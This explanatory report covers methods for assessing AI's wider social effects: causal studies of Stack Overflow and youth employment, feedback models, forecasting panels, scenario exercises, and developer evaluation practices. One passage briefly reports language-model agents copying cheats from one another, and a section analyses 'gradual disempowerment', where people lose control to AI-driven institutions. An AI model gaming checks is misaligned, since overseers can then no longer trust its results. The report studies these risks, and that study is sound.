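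In the United States, state laws set the reporting duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such incidents include a theft of model weights or a loss of control that injures someone. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, to report each year from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services.

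The EU's definition includes some second-order harms because it contains the word "indirectly", but a provider can report a harm only after learning of it and seeing a likely link to its system. California's and New York's rules concern catastrophes and near-catastrophes. The count of crisis referrals comes closest to measuring what happens to ordinary users, and a regulator who also collected the number of users could turn it into a rate. But that rate would rise if a chatbot got better at detecting distress, even if users were no more distressed.

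### Difference-in-differences

If there was no randomised trial, an assessor can use difference-in-differences to estimate what would have happened without the system. This method compares the change in a group that got the system with the change over the same period in a group that did not.

Suppose some schools in a district adopt the homework chatbot in January. These are the average marks in algebra exams that pupils sat without AI:

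| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with the chatbot | 62 | 60 | −2 |
| Schools without it | 58 | 61 | +3 |
| Difference between them | +4 | −1 | **−5** |

The chatbot lowered marks by an estimated 5 points. The first group, which had the chatbot, scored 60, but it would have reached 65 if it had improved as much as the second. Comparing the two groups only after January gives a loss of 1 point because it ignores the first group's head start. Looking only at the schools with the chatbot gives a loss of 2 points because it ignores the rise in marks elsewhere, which may have happened because the exam was easier.

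The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Nobody can observe this directly, but an assessor can check whether the groups moved together in earlier terms. If the first group had already been slipping by 2 points a term relative to the second, only 3 of the 5 points could be attributed to the chatbot. Parallel trends in earlier terms make the assumption more plausible, but something else, such as a new head of mathematics, could still have made the groups diverge in the month the chatbot was introduced.

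### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) used difference-in-differences to test whether ChatGPT reduced this activity. Weekly posts (questions and answers) fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. But weekly posts had already been falling by about 7,000 each year since 2016.

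The researchers compared it with four similar sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then did badly. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site called Segmentfault, whose users could not officially get ChatGPT. The data ran from January 2022 to May 2023, with 48 weeks before the release and 25 after it. The model was

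log(posts*ₚₜ*) = *αₚ* + *λₜ* + *β* × treated*ₚₜ* + *εₚₜ*.

Here *αₚ* is the usual size of site *p*, and *λₜ* captures whatever affected all the sites in week *t*, such as a holiday. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the extra change on Stack Overflow. The remainder, *ε*, is random variation. Because the model uses logarithms, the effects are proportional, so a huge site can be compared with small ones.

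Activity on Stack Overflow fell relative to the other sites by an average of 15 percent over the six months after the release, and by about 25 percent by the end of that period. A second version of the model estimated the effect separately for each week, including weeks before the release, to check whether the sites had already begun to diverge. If the earlier trend had continued, Stack Overflow would have lost about 3,500 weekly posts in those six months, leaving 56,500. The actual figure of 40,000 is 29 percent lower, which is similar to the model's estimate of 25 percent.

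del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25 percent a lower bound because of spillover, since some people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too. The other possible errors are harder to sign. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted the lives of many Russian-speaking programmers in the same period, and Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT appeared, which removed some activity that ChatGPT itself had created. Still, four sites in different countries and subjects would all have to be misleading in the same direction to explain away a gap that large.

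Users asked 207,000 questions on the site in March 2014, the peak month, and 1,442 in July 2026, a fall of 99 percent, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. ChatGPT did not cause all of that fall, since the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, as Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*.

The mix of questions has also changed. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. Knowledge at Wharton describes a related study of the months after ChatGPT's release, in which posts on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent and questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent.

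Users now ask each other far fewer hard questions, although hard questions make up a larger share of the total. Even if only a quarter of the 60,000 weekly posts in late 2022 were questions, users were asking about 65,000 a month, of which 15 percent, or nearly 10,000, were advanced. By July 2026 they were asking fewer than 1,500 questions of any kind a month.

Nobody could repeat the 2024 study on today's data. Models are now very good at mathematics, and Chinese programmers have capable models, so the four comparison sites are no longer less exposed to the technology than Stack Overflow. Researchers could measure the effect only while some similar group went without the technology. The study was also possible only because Stack Overflow had published its records for years. However, it measured posts, which are weak evidence of whether programmers are worse off. Many presumably get a faster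 answer from a chatbot, but other people with the same problem can't read that answer, and it isn't available to train later models.

### Young workers and missing jobs

For employment, the estimated effect of AI varies several-fold with the choice of counterfactual. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could help with. In the version of November 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent in the exposed occupations, relative to others. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extend the data to June 2026:

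| Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

Exposed occupations employ 11 percent fewer young workers than in 2022, while less exposed occupations employ 10 percent more. The shortfall in exposed occupations is 11 percent if their employment of young workers would otherwise have stayed the same, and about 19 percent if it would have grown as fast as in less exposed occupations (89/110 is about 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them.

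The headline shortfall has gone from 13 percent to 16 and then 19, but the first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, while the last is the simple comparison above. By that comparison, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent a year later, a rise of 4 points rather than 6.

The less exposed jobs may also have gained workers who would otherwise have taken more exposed ones. A graduate who can't find a job as a junior programmer may take one in a warehouse, which lowers the first row of the table and raises the second. If all the growth in less exposed jobs came from such people, those jobs would otherwise have stayed at 100 and the shortfall would be 11 percent. The true shortfall is probably between 11 percent and the estimate that assumes nobody moved, because less exposed jobs also grew for older workers.

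Other things changed around the time of ChatGPT's release. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several of these when comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
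|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap. The jobs most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the researchers' measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

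Education is the strongest rival explanation in this table, since adjusting for it halves the gap. But the adjustment is hard to interpret. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so comparing only jobs with similar shares of graduates may remove part of AI's effect. Or it may remove the effect of a separate problem, such as the harm that school and college closures did to the same young people. With all three adjustments, the 95 percent interval runs from about −19 points to +3, which includes zero.

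The pandemic boom explains some of the fall, but apparently not all of it. Exposed occupations pulled ahead by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since fallen back by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom's gain by November 2022. If the end of the boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped then.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points (interval −6 to +1) in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which may account for part of the disagreement. ADP's sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the economy as a whole, and some of the missing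 jobs may have moved to small firms outside the sample.

Two patterns do point towards AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude users mostly have it do the work for them, but showed no similar pattern in occupations where users mostly work alongside it. The fall was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most, although those states probably differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect, which seems right. Young people have fallen behind in exposed office jobs, and AI is a plausible contributor, but it could account for most of the gap or very little of it.

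The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, used past growth rather than other workers as the counterfactual. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their November 2026 estimate that the United States has 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

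A gap from a trend includes the effects of everything that has changed since the trend ended. The two organisations themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The size of the gap also depends on how fast white-collar work would have grown over the seven years since 2019. If growth had slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population, that slowdown would account for the whole gap. The estimate is good evidence that white-collar hiring is weak, but we can infer little from it about how much AI has contributed.

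### What to arrange before release

Much of this uncertainty arose because ChatGPT became available to most of the world on one day, so researchers had no comparable group still waiting for access. A developer, school district or employer introducing a smaller product can plan how to measure its effects, which costs little if done early.

With a staggered rollout, groups get the system at different times. A district with 60 schools could draw lots to decide the order:

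| | Autumn | Spring | Next autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 schools | Chatbot | Chatbot | Chatbot |
| 20 schools | None | Chatbot | Chatbot |
| 20 schools | None | None | Chatbot |

Every school eventually gets the chatbot, which makes the plan easier to defend than a trial in which some schools never get it. The last group to get it provides a comparison for two terms, but to measure effects over two years, the district would have to make that group wait two years.

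The analysis should compare schools only with others that are still waiting. Suppose the chatbot lowers marks by 2 points for every term of use. In spring, marks fall by 2 points in the second group and by another 2 in the first. Comparing those two groups would suggest that the chatbot has no effect. Comparing the second group with the third, whose marks hold steady, would correctly show a 2-point drop.

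A developer can do something similar with an update by keeping a small random sample of users on the old version for several months. This is unsuitable for an update that fixes a dangerous fault, and it works badly for products whose users share what they produce.

Baseline data have to come from before the rollout, because nobody can go back and test pupils who had never used a chatbot. One earlier exam is enough for the simple calculation, but checking for parallel trends requires several. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could separate the pandemic boom from later changes only because some of their records began in 2018. The district should also ask pupils in every group how much they use other chatbots, to find out whether it is comparing this product with no AI or with the free alternatives.

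Researchers need access to records they can link. ADP hides the identity of firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that hired fewer young people, and had to rely on averages for occupations and states. For the schools, a trusted body could hold a key that connects each pupil's chatbot use to exam marks, and give researchers the joined records without names. The contract with the vendor should guarantee this, along with a dated list of changes to the model, its instructions and its filters. Without that list, researchers might be unable to tell whether a new version of the chatbot or a flu outbreak caused a drop in marks.

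The last thing to settle in advance is which results will lead to action, because people who have already committed to a product find reasons to wait. Suppose the district normally gets four serious complaints a month about online tools. Random variation alone will produce some bad months, so a low trigger causes false alarms and a high one delays the response. If complaints arrive independently, the trade-off looks like this:

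| Trigger | False alarm within a year, if nothing has changed | Detection within three months, if complaints have doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more complaints in a month | 47% | 91% |
| 10 or more in a month | 9% | 63% |

The district could use both thresholds. At eight complaints, someone would read them and look for a common cause, which takes little effort if the alarm is false. At ten, the district would stop the rollout to further schools until the vendor had explained the rise. For a very severe event, such as a chatbot encouraging a pupil to self-harm, one confirmed case should be enough to suspend the feature involved. Each trigger also needs a named person with authority to act on it and a deadline for doing so.

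## Reasoning about society-wide and long-run change

When a third-order effect reaches everybody, there is usually no comparison group. A school district can create one by making some schools wait for a chatbot, but a country has only one examination system and one labour market. The effect may also take longer to appear than a government or company can wait before deciding. Assessors then have to use assumptions to estimate what would have happened without the system, and find out which of those assumptions their conclusion depends on.

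### A feedback loop in numbers

Some third-order effects strengthen their own causes. Suppose people increasingly ask AI to do everyday calculations, such as comparing two loans. Those who rely on it stop practising, and after a year they can no longer do the calculations themselves or tell when an answer is wrong. They are then likely to rely on AI even more.

A very simple model of this has two assumptions. First, the share of people who cannot check answers next year equals the share who rely on AI this year, *Rₜ*. Second, 20 percent of people rely on AI whatever happens, and every 10-point rise in the share who cannot check adds 10 × *b* points to reliance. Together they give

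*Rₜ₊₁* = 0.20 + *bRₜ*.

If *b* is 0.5, reliance rises from 20 percent to 30 percent (0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20), then to 35 percent. It levels off at *R* = 0.20/(1 − *b*), or 40 percent.

| Strength of the feedback, *b* | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 35% | 39% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 34% | 44% | 59% | 65% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 49% | 74% | 91% | 100% |

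The highest and lowest rows are 6 points apart after one year and 51 points apart after ten. It is therefore hard to tell from early figures whether reliance will level off at a minority of people or spread to everyone.

In this model each year's rise is *b* times the previous year's, so we could calculate *b* from three perfectly accurate annual surveys. Real surveys are too noisy for that. If each covers 1,000 people, chance alone can shift the measured change between two surveys by almost 4 points, and the second-year rise in the top row is only 5 points.

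A trial would give a better estimate of *b*. Researchers could teach a random half of 2,000 people to check AI's calculations, then measure how many in each half rely on it a year later. If the training raises the share who can check by 40 percentage points and lowers reliance by 20, *b* is 20/40, or 0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.11. That puts long-run reliance between 33 and 51 percent. If the estimate were 0.7 with the same margin, long-run reliance could be anywhere from 49 to 100 percent. Strong feedback is harder to forecast because 1 − *b* is close to zero, so small errors in *b* have large effects.

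The trial would also miss some of the feedback. People may copy their friends, in which case *b* is larger for a whole country than for 1,000 trained people scattered through it. However, a scandal over bad loans might weaken the loop by sending people back to practising, and having few people who can check the AI would be less harmful if it were very accurate.

### Simulated populations

An agent-based simulation models many individuals separately instead of describing the population with a single equation. The modeller supplies a population of agents (simulated people), rules for how each one acts, and a network that determines who sees whom. In each round, every agent acts and the computer updates what its neighbours see. Many runs with different settings produce a range of outcomes for the whole population, including patterns that an average would hide, such as reliance that spreads through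 some towns and not others.

The rules are the weak point, because a modeller who can adjust enough of them can reproduce almost any past pattern, and two sets of rules that fit the past equally well may lead to different predictions.

Some researchers now use language models instead of hand-written rules to simulate people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave 500 simulated users profiles based on an American election survey and put them on a bare social network where they could post, repost and follow one another. The users sorted themselves into partisan groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and extreme voices spread further than moderate ones. The researchers then tried six remedies, such as showing posts in chronological order. The improvements were modest, and some remedies made one of the problems worse.

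Real social networks show the same three patterns, which is evidence that the simulation is realistic. But the underlying model's training data presumably included many descriptions of echo chambers, so the model may have simply reproduced the patterns from those descriptions.

Park and colleagues (2024) compared stand-ins with real individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and asked the person and the stand-in the same survey questions. Two weeks later, people repeated their earlier answers about 81 percent of the time. The stand-ins matched those answers about 69 percent of the time, or 85 percent as well as the people matched themselves. The stand-ins were less accurate at predicting what people did in games played for money.

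That is good performance on familiar questions, but a simulation of long-run change must also predict how people alter their habits over years, in circumstances nobody has yet been in. Its agents must also influence one another realistically. The language model agents in Vaid's experiments copied accepted cheats from one another, but this does not show that people would copy at the same rate. For now, stand-ins seem most useful for choosing which of 20 possible remedies to test with people.

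### Economic models

Economists have been modelling whole systems for longer. They start with data on tasks, wages and costs, assume that firms adopt whatever is cheaper, and calculate where output, employment and pay settle.

One of the simplest such models comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks in the American economy, weighted by their value, and that for 23 percent of those it would be worth the cost within ten years. In these tasks, total costs would fall by about 14.4 percent. The gain in productivity over the decade is the product of the three:

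0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7 percent.

Anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute. The estimate of cost savings, for example, came from experiments with early chatbots. If firms found AI worthwhile for three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be six times as large, or about 4 percent.

The formula adds up savings on existing tasks, so whatever its inputs, it omits new kinds of work and AI that speeds up research. Growth can be enormous in models that include these effects, but it depends heavily on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does 80 percent of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, output per worker can rise at most fivefold, or twentyfold if AI does 95 percent.

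Economic output is also an incomplete measure of how people fare. If a family hires a tutor because a chatbot has weakened their daughter's algebra skills, the tutor's fee adds to national income, which doesn't count the loss of skill. An assessor interested in skills or trust needs to model those separately, usually with much poorer data.

### What expert panels forecast, and what happened

An assessor can ask many informed people for numerical estimates instead of writing down a mechanism. The most ambitious attempt is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 with philanthropic funding. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry experts and policy specialists. The same questions go to 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters",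 who have unusually good forecasting records on geopolitical questions.

Panellists get a new survey each month. Every question comes with background figures and a rule for determining the right answer later. For quantities, panellists give low, central and high estimates, and they explain their reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

The institute rewards accuracy with what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which makes honesty the best policy. One such rule penalises a forecast by the square of its error. If a panellist believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the average penalty will be

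*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Someone who thinks an event is 30 percent likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30 percent, and 0.25 for reporting 10 percent to seem level-headed. The rule loses much of its force for events in 2040, since nobody can settle the score for years.

People who accept an invitation to such a panel may differ from those who decline. Of LEAP's respondents, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Only 8 percent worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed.

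The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. The median expert also expected the share of adults who use AI daily for companionship or emotional support to rise from 6 percent to 15 percent by 2030 and 30 percent by 2040. These forecasts are very uncertain. Across the questions, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

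Forecasts about AI's abilities have already aged badly.

| Question | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics | 60% chance by 2040 | Apparently solved in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |
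| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. According to a reader's comment below the article, the test had only 15 problems, and the new model solved five. The task-length figures come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the other outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd sits on the panel and admits to having underestimated progress too.

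Five misses in one direction are weaker evidence against the panel than five independent misses would be, because all five questions depend on how fast AI improves. A panel that misjudged that speed would miss on all of them. Another survey did much better over a shorter period. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent predicted a FrontierMath score of 40 percent for 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, was 20 points too low.

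There is less evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of AI's social effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, but predicting little change over a year or so is easy, and LEAP's more informative social questions mostly concern 2030 and 2040. Assessors who raise forecasts because AI has improved faster than expected should probably raise those for social effects by less than those for capabilities, because the share of work that AI assists exceeded its forecast by far less than maths scores did.

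Experience forecasting one field may not transfer to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's abilities well did so largely by extending steady trends, and that this method does not work for politics or culture. Expert knowledge may not help much either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

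The wording of a question also limits what the answers can show. LEAP asked which of three scenarios for AI progress the world of 2030 would most resemble. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that even the "slow" scenario was more ambitious than many outside forecasts, which left people who expected less progress without a suitable option. In spring 2026 the panel considered whether AI will make people better or worse at certain things over 20 years. About 73 percent of experts expected people to get better at solving problems, and 68 percent expected them to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. These answers are useful, but nobody can score their accuracy without agreed tests of abilities such as problem-solving.

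### Forecasting a cause

Even an accurate forecast may not isolate AI's effect. LEAP's median expert expects recruits with a year's experience or less to make up about 7 percent of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, compared with 15 percent in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists attributed the drop to AI and others to the wider economy. A figure of 7 percent would be consistent with both explanations, so the assessor would still not know how much AI contributed.

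Conditional forecasts estimate what will happen if something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress, including a ten-year jump in life expectancy. A conditional forecast can mislead about causes, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Suppose forecasters expect lower exam marks in countries that ban homework chatbots. They may think the ban would lower marks, or that governments are more likely to ban chatbots where marks are already falling.

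One remedy is to add the other likely causes to the question and compare forecasts whose conditions differ only in whether there is a ban. Ten causes with two values each make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for human panellists but feasible for AI forecasters. According to Alexander, AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, although about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones. To test how well they predict the effects of a change, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Success there would be encouraging, but the game's rules stay fixed during play, whereas those of a society can change.

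AI forecasters have had the same trouble predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If the September solution holds up, the squared-error penalty for that forecast is 0.95², or about 0.90, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

Even a long record of scores does little to show who forecasts very rare events accurately. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If no catastrophe happens by 2030, a panel that said 0.3 percent and one that said 3 percent will have almost identical scores.

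### Scenario exercises

A scenario exercise is a way to find questions that the organisers of a forecasting panel did not think to ask. The exercise's organisers bring together people who would be affected by a change and give them a short account of a possible future, with the facts behind it. A facilitator then moves the story forward a year or two at a time, and at each step the participants say what they would do and what they would need.

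For homework chatbots, the participants might be pupils, parents, teachers, an exam board and a university admissions office. The story might begin when homework no longer shows what pupils know. Teachers say they would stop marking it. The admissions office says it would rely more on exams, and the board says new ones would take three years to write. A parent asks what happens to pupils who sit exams before then. That question belongs on the map of consequences, and an assessor working alone could easily have missed it.

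The exercise produces a list of consequences, decisions and early signs, with a record of who disagreed. The list contains no probabilities, and organisers should not present a show of hands as a forecast. Exercises fail when the opening story is so vivid that nobody considers another, when officials talk over pupils, or when people describe what they ought to do instead of what they would do. Running separate groups with different opening stories guards against the first problem. If every group identifies the gap before the new exams, that finding probably doesn't depend on how the organisers told the story.

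Written scenarios can also include checkable claims. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about very fast AI progress published in 2025, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd estimates that Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion that month, although events overall have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. An earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, did well on technology, but Nardo finds that most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed. Those predictions matter most for third-order effects, so it seems better to use scenarios to prepare for several futures than to pick one.

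### Gradual disempowerment as a test case

All these methods are hardest to apply to predictions about society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden takeover, hostile AI or single major advance. Firms now need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence means that institutions have to serve people to some extent.

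AI could remove that dependence, even if no one intends it to. A firm or ministry may gain by replacing people with AI, and competitors that hold back may lose. The effects then reinforce one another. For example, companies with few employees can lobby for rules that favour AI, and a government that gets little of its revenue from taxes on wages has less reason to listen to wage earners.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, turns the idea into a risk pathway: AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. This version is easier to test but narrower. A generous state income would prevent the last step, but it would not address Kulveit and colleagues' concern, because people who live on payments from a state that doesn't need them have little power to stop it from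 cutting those payments.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises the serious objection that gradual scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could instead bring down the governments, supply chains or investors that AI development depends on. That might prevent a slow loss of control, but the crisis could itself be a disaster.

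Another objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners no longer work, for example, but politicians still seek their votes. This is only partly reassuring, because the countries they vote in still depend on other people's work. A more hopeful reply is that AI could help voters notice that they are losing power and organise to stop it. That would depend on who controls the systems and on whether acting together requires more sacrifice than any one country or firm will accept.

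The argument is also hard to refute, because any year without visible harm is consistent with a slow decline. Evaluators can make it more testable by stating in advance which observations would count for or against it.

| Step in the argument | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms need people less | Wages take a falling share of income in the industries that use most AI | That share holds steady while AI use multiplies |
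| Governments need people less | Taxes on wages shrink as a share of revenue, and policy follows voters' wishes less closely | Governments restrict profitable uses of AI under public pressure, and enforce the rules |
| People cannot take tasks back | Organisations that try to do without AI can't find staff with the skills | They manage it within months at modest cost |
| The losses reinforce one another | Where wages lose ground first, workers later lose legal protection | Such places strengthen workers' protection |

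No single row would settle whether the argument is right. Suppose someone gives the argument a 10 percent chance of being right, and thinks a falling wage share is 80 percent likely if it is right and 50 percent likely if it is wrong, since trade and company mergers can also lower the wage share. Observing the fall would multiply the odds that the argument is right by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which raises its probability from 10 percent to only about 15 percent. The last row would be stronger evidence, because fewer rival explanations predict that sequence.

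How much people use AI is a poor indicator of gradual disempowerment, because a person who gets AI's help with 18 percent of a job may become more influential. The lack of large effects on total employment so far is also weak evidence against an argument about change over decades, and the shortfall in young workers' jobs is weak evidence for it. On present evidence, gradual disempowerment is a coherent pathway whose early steps people can measure, but nobody has good grounds for giving it a precise probability.

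### Deciding before the effects are clear

While people wait for better evidence about a technology, it becomes harder to change, as David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change the technology easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and organisations have built their work around it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. The feedback model illustrates it. In year 1 the possible futures are only 6 points apart, and by year 10, if *b* is 0.8, nine in ten people rely on AI.

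Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct instead of relying on foresight alone. Suppose a one-year chatbot contract costs a school district $10,000 more than a longer one, and the longer one would cost $300,000 to leave. If there is a 10 percent chance that the district will want to leave, the one-year contract saves $30,000 in exit costs on average, which justifies the extra $10,000. The same reasoning applies when a ministry shifts marks from homework to exams for two years, with a review, instead of rewriting the law.

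People can use early indicators to decide when to use that flexibility. These should come from the beginning of the causal chain, where changes appear first. In the loan example, that means testing a sample of people each year to see whether they can spot a wrong answer, long before bad loans show up in bankruptcy figures. A low score should trigger a response agreed beforehand, such as more teaching without AI.

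This softens the dilemma only where reversal is possible. In the feedback model, people who resume practice are assumed to be competent again within a year, but that fails if the teachers have retired and nobody has replaced them. A country can guard against this by keeping some teachers, courses and workplaces that do the task without AI, even when they look inefficient. Some effects cannot be reversed. For example, nobody can recall a model's released weights once others have copied them. Decisions with such effects need evidence beforehand, and the burden of providing it should be heavier.

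## Who pays for risk evaluation and who carries it out

Evidence about later consequences is expensive, and whoever pays for it strongly influences which effects are measured. Developers fund and run many evaluations of their own models. Charities, governments and universities pay for others, and lawmakers are now debating whether to require evaluations that developers do not control.

### What developers and outsiders report

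*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers publish about their models with what others publish. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. It scores the reporting on seven kinds of impact, where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail for readers to understand the result.

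Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside papers 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers on these impacts and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but they scored a developer's report even if it ignored the subject. The scores also reflect only how much detail a source gave, so a high score does not mean the evaluation was sound.

The trend in developers' reports is easier to interpret. Combining the study's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models, gives these scores:

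| Impact | 2022 (17 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Some of the decline may come from newer developers who report little, but Reuel and colleagues found declines within companies too. Meta, for example, reported its bias evaluations in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

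Many developers used to report environmental impacts, so they knew how to do it. One told the researchers that the subject had become touchy and that companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because an offensive reply can embarrass a company and because such content is easier to measure than most other impacts. Another developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers interviewed only ten people, so these remarks suggest reasons but don't show how common those reasons are.

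Outsiders fill some of the gaps. They study bias, unequal performance and sensitive content in detail, although mostly in popular American and Chinese models. They cannot work out a model's carbon emissions without knowing how much computing the developer used and where. They also rarely cover the people who label training data and screen disturbing material. These workers are hard to study because developers seldom disclose who they are, and only 8 percent of developers' reports mention their work.

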